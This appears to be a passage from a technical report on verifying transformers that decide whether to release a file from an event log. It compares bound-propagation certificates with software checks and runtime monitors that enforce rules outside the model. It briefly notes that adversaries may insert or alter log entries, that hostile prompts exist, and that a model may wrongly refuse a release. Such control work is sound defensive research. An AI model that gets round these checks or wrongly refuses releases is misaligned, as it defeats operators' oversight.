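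*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds for a different step, the multiplication of queries by keys. If q and k both lie between 0 and 2, their product is at most 2q and also at most 2k. At q = 2 and k = 0.5, the first bound gives 4 and the second gives 1, which is the exact product. When q is less than k, the first bound is tighter. An earlier method always used the same bound, but the paper's tool, BuFFeT, chooses between the two or searches for the best mixture.

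The experiments covered 1,400 verification tasks on models that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. The models had one to six layers and included TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Each task measured how far the vector for a single word could move without changing the answer. On six-layer models, the mixture search certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's. It took about 16 minutes per task on film reviews, while the earlier method took 11 seconds. The standard models used a simplified layer normalisation that doesn't divide by the spread of the values, which avoids one of the operations that complicated the theory in earlier sections.

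Ataei's certificates apply to GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but only to one attention head at a time. He proved that finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, if both can vary continuously within boxes and one of them supplies the query. His method instead calculates an upper limit on the worst case. When every token vector could move by 0.1 per cent of its length, the limit exceeded the worst case by at most 10 per cent of the head's range of motion in every test. At 1 per cent, the limit was that accurate in only 37 per cent of tests. CROWN, a widely used form of bound propagation, was far faster but typically 4 to 22 times less accurate. Ataei's method took a median of 382 seconds to certify one head reading 13 tokens.

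GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and errors in the bounds build up across layers. Ataei also studied the part of a block's output that a linear approximation leaves out. He predicted from theory that CROWN would overestimate the largest possible effect on this part by a median factor of 140, and for small changes CROWN did worse than predicted. Certifying a whole language model over a long log is therefore well beyond what these methods have achieved.

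These certificates prove only that small changes to the input leave the model's answer the same, whereas an operator wants to know whether the answer is right. If the model wrongly releases a file, a certificate could prove that it also does so on all similar inputs. An adversary adds or replaces whole log entries rather than making small changes. Even a small change, such as replacing "refuse" with "approve", often should change the answer.

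Verification research concentrates on small changes partly because most tasks have no exact definition of a correct answer. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of classifying animal pictures. Nobody can define precisely which pictures show a dog, and if someone could, a neural network would probably be unnecessary. The five sample rules do have exact definitions, so an operator can enforce them without verifying a network.

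### Checks outside the model

Suppose the model can only request a release, and ordinary software applies the rule to the log before opening the file. If the software computes f correctly, the file opens only when

T_θ(w) = 1 and f(w) = 1.

No log can then cause a release that breaks the rule, whatever the weights θ. The guarantee still holds after fine-tuning or compression and under hostile prompts, because the proof does not depend on the weights. The software needs only a few operations per log entry for the first four rules, and polynomial time for the clause rule, which it checks by forward chaining.

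Rezazadeh and Davoodi list several tools that work this way. AgentSpec, RvLLM and ProbGuard monitor a language model while it runs and enforce stated conditions on its actions. Erase-and-Check puts a safety filter around the model and gives guarantees against hostile prompts of limited length. Rezazadeh and Davoodi point out that such tools guarantee properties of the wrapper or the recorded actions, not of the network inside.

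That is usually the guarantee an operator needs for releasing a file, but it holds only if every route to the file passes through the check and the log is accurate. The model can still refuse to request a file that it should release. The software can prevent this by making the decision without the model.

The software may contain mistakes as well, but it is far easier to verify than a network. Lustre can express two rules that C-RASP can't. The toggle rule needs one bit that flips at each press:

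`T = (false -> pre(T)) xor press`

The latest-switch rule needs one bit that becomes true at an unlock, becomes false at a lock, and otherwise keeps its previous value. Kind2 can directly check programs that keep this kind of state, for logs of every length.

A check can also use the model's written reasoning. For the clause rule, the model can list the clauses it applied, in order, and the software can confirm that each clause is in the policy and that its conditions were already facts or proved statements. If every step is valid and the last one proves "release", the conclusion is correct no matter how the model found it. But the model can fail to find a proof that exists, so the software would have to run forward chaining itself to detect a wrongful refusal.

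### A procedure for the five rules

If each event reaches the system as a token from a fixed list, ordinary code should make the decision. If the events are in free text, such as emails, a model can label each one and code can apply the rule to the labels. A model should apply the whole rule only if there is a reason to keep the decision inside the network. In that case, compiled weights are the safest choice for the approval and majority rules, provided that the precision and input format meet the conditions compilation requires.

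| Rule | Code outside the model | What to verify | What only tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | one bit, set at the first approval | the code, or a C-RASP program before compiling it | whether a model recognises approvals in free text |
| Majority | one counter, up for approvals and down for refusals | the code, or a C-RASP program before compiling it | how a large trained model handles near-ties |
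| Latest switch | one bit, updated at each lock or unlock | the code | how a trained model handles long gaps |
| Toggle | one bit, flipped at each press | the code, and each running total that a model writes | a trained model's answers in a single pass |
| Clause | forward chaining | the code, and each step of a model's proof | whether a model translates a written policy into the right clauses |

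For a trained network that decides alone, exhaustive checks can prove compliance on very short logs, and it may be possible to analyze the weights if the network has only one layer. For anything larger, the operator has to rely on tests, which should include the rare and hostile logs described in the previous two sections. Testing is also the only option for a rule with no agreed f.

When a model labels the events, its mistakes affect the rules differently, as mistakes in written reasoning steps do. One harmless entry misread as an approval can wrongly release the file under the approval rule, but a misread entry changes the majority rule's result only if the vote was already close. The operator can avoid the problem under the approval rule by accepting approvals only from a signed form or a button that outsiders can't use, so that no model has to recognise them.
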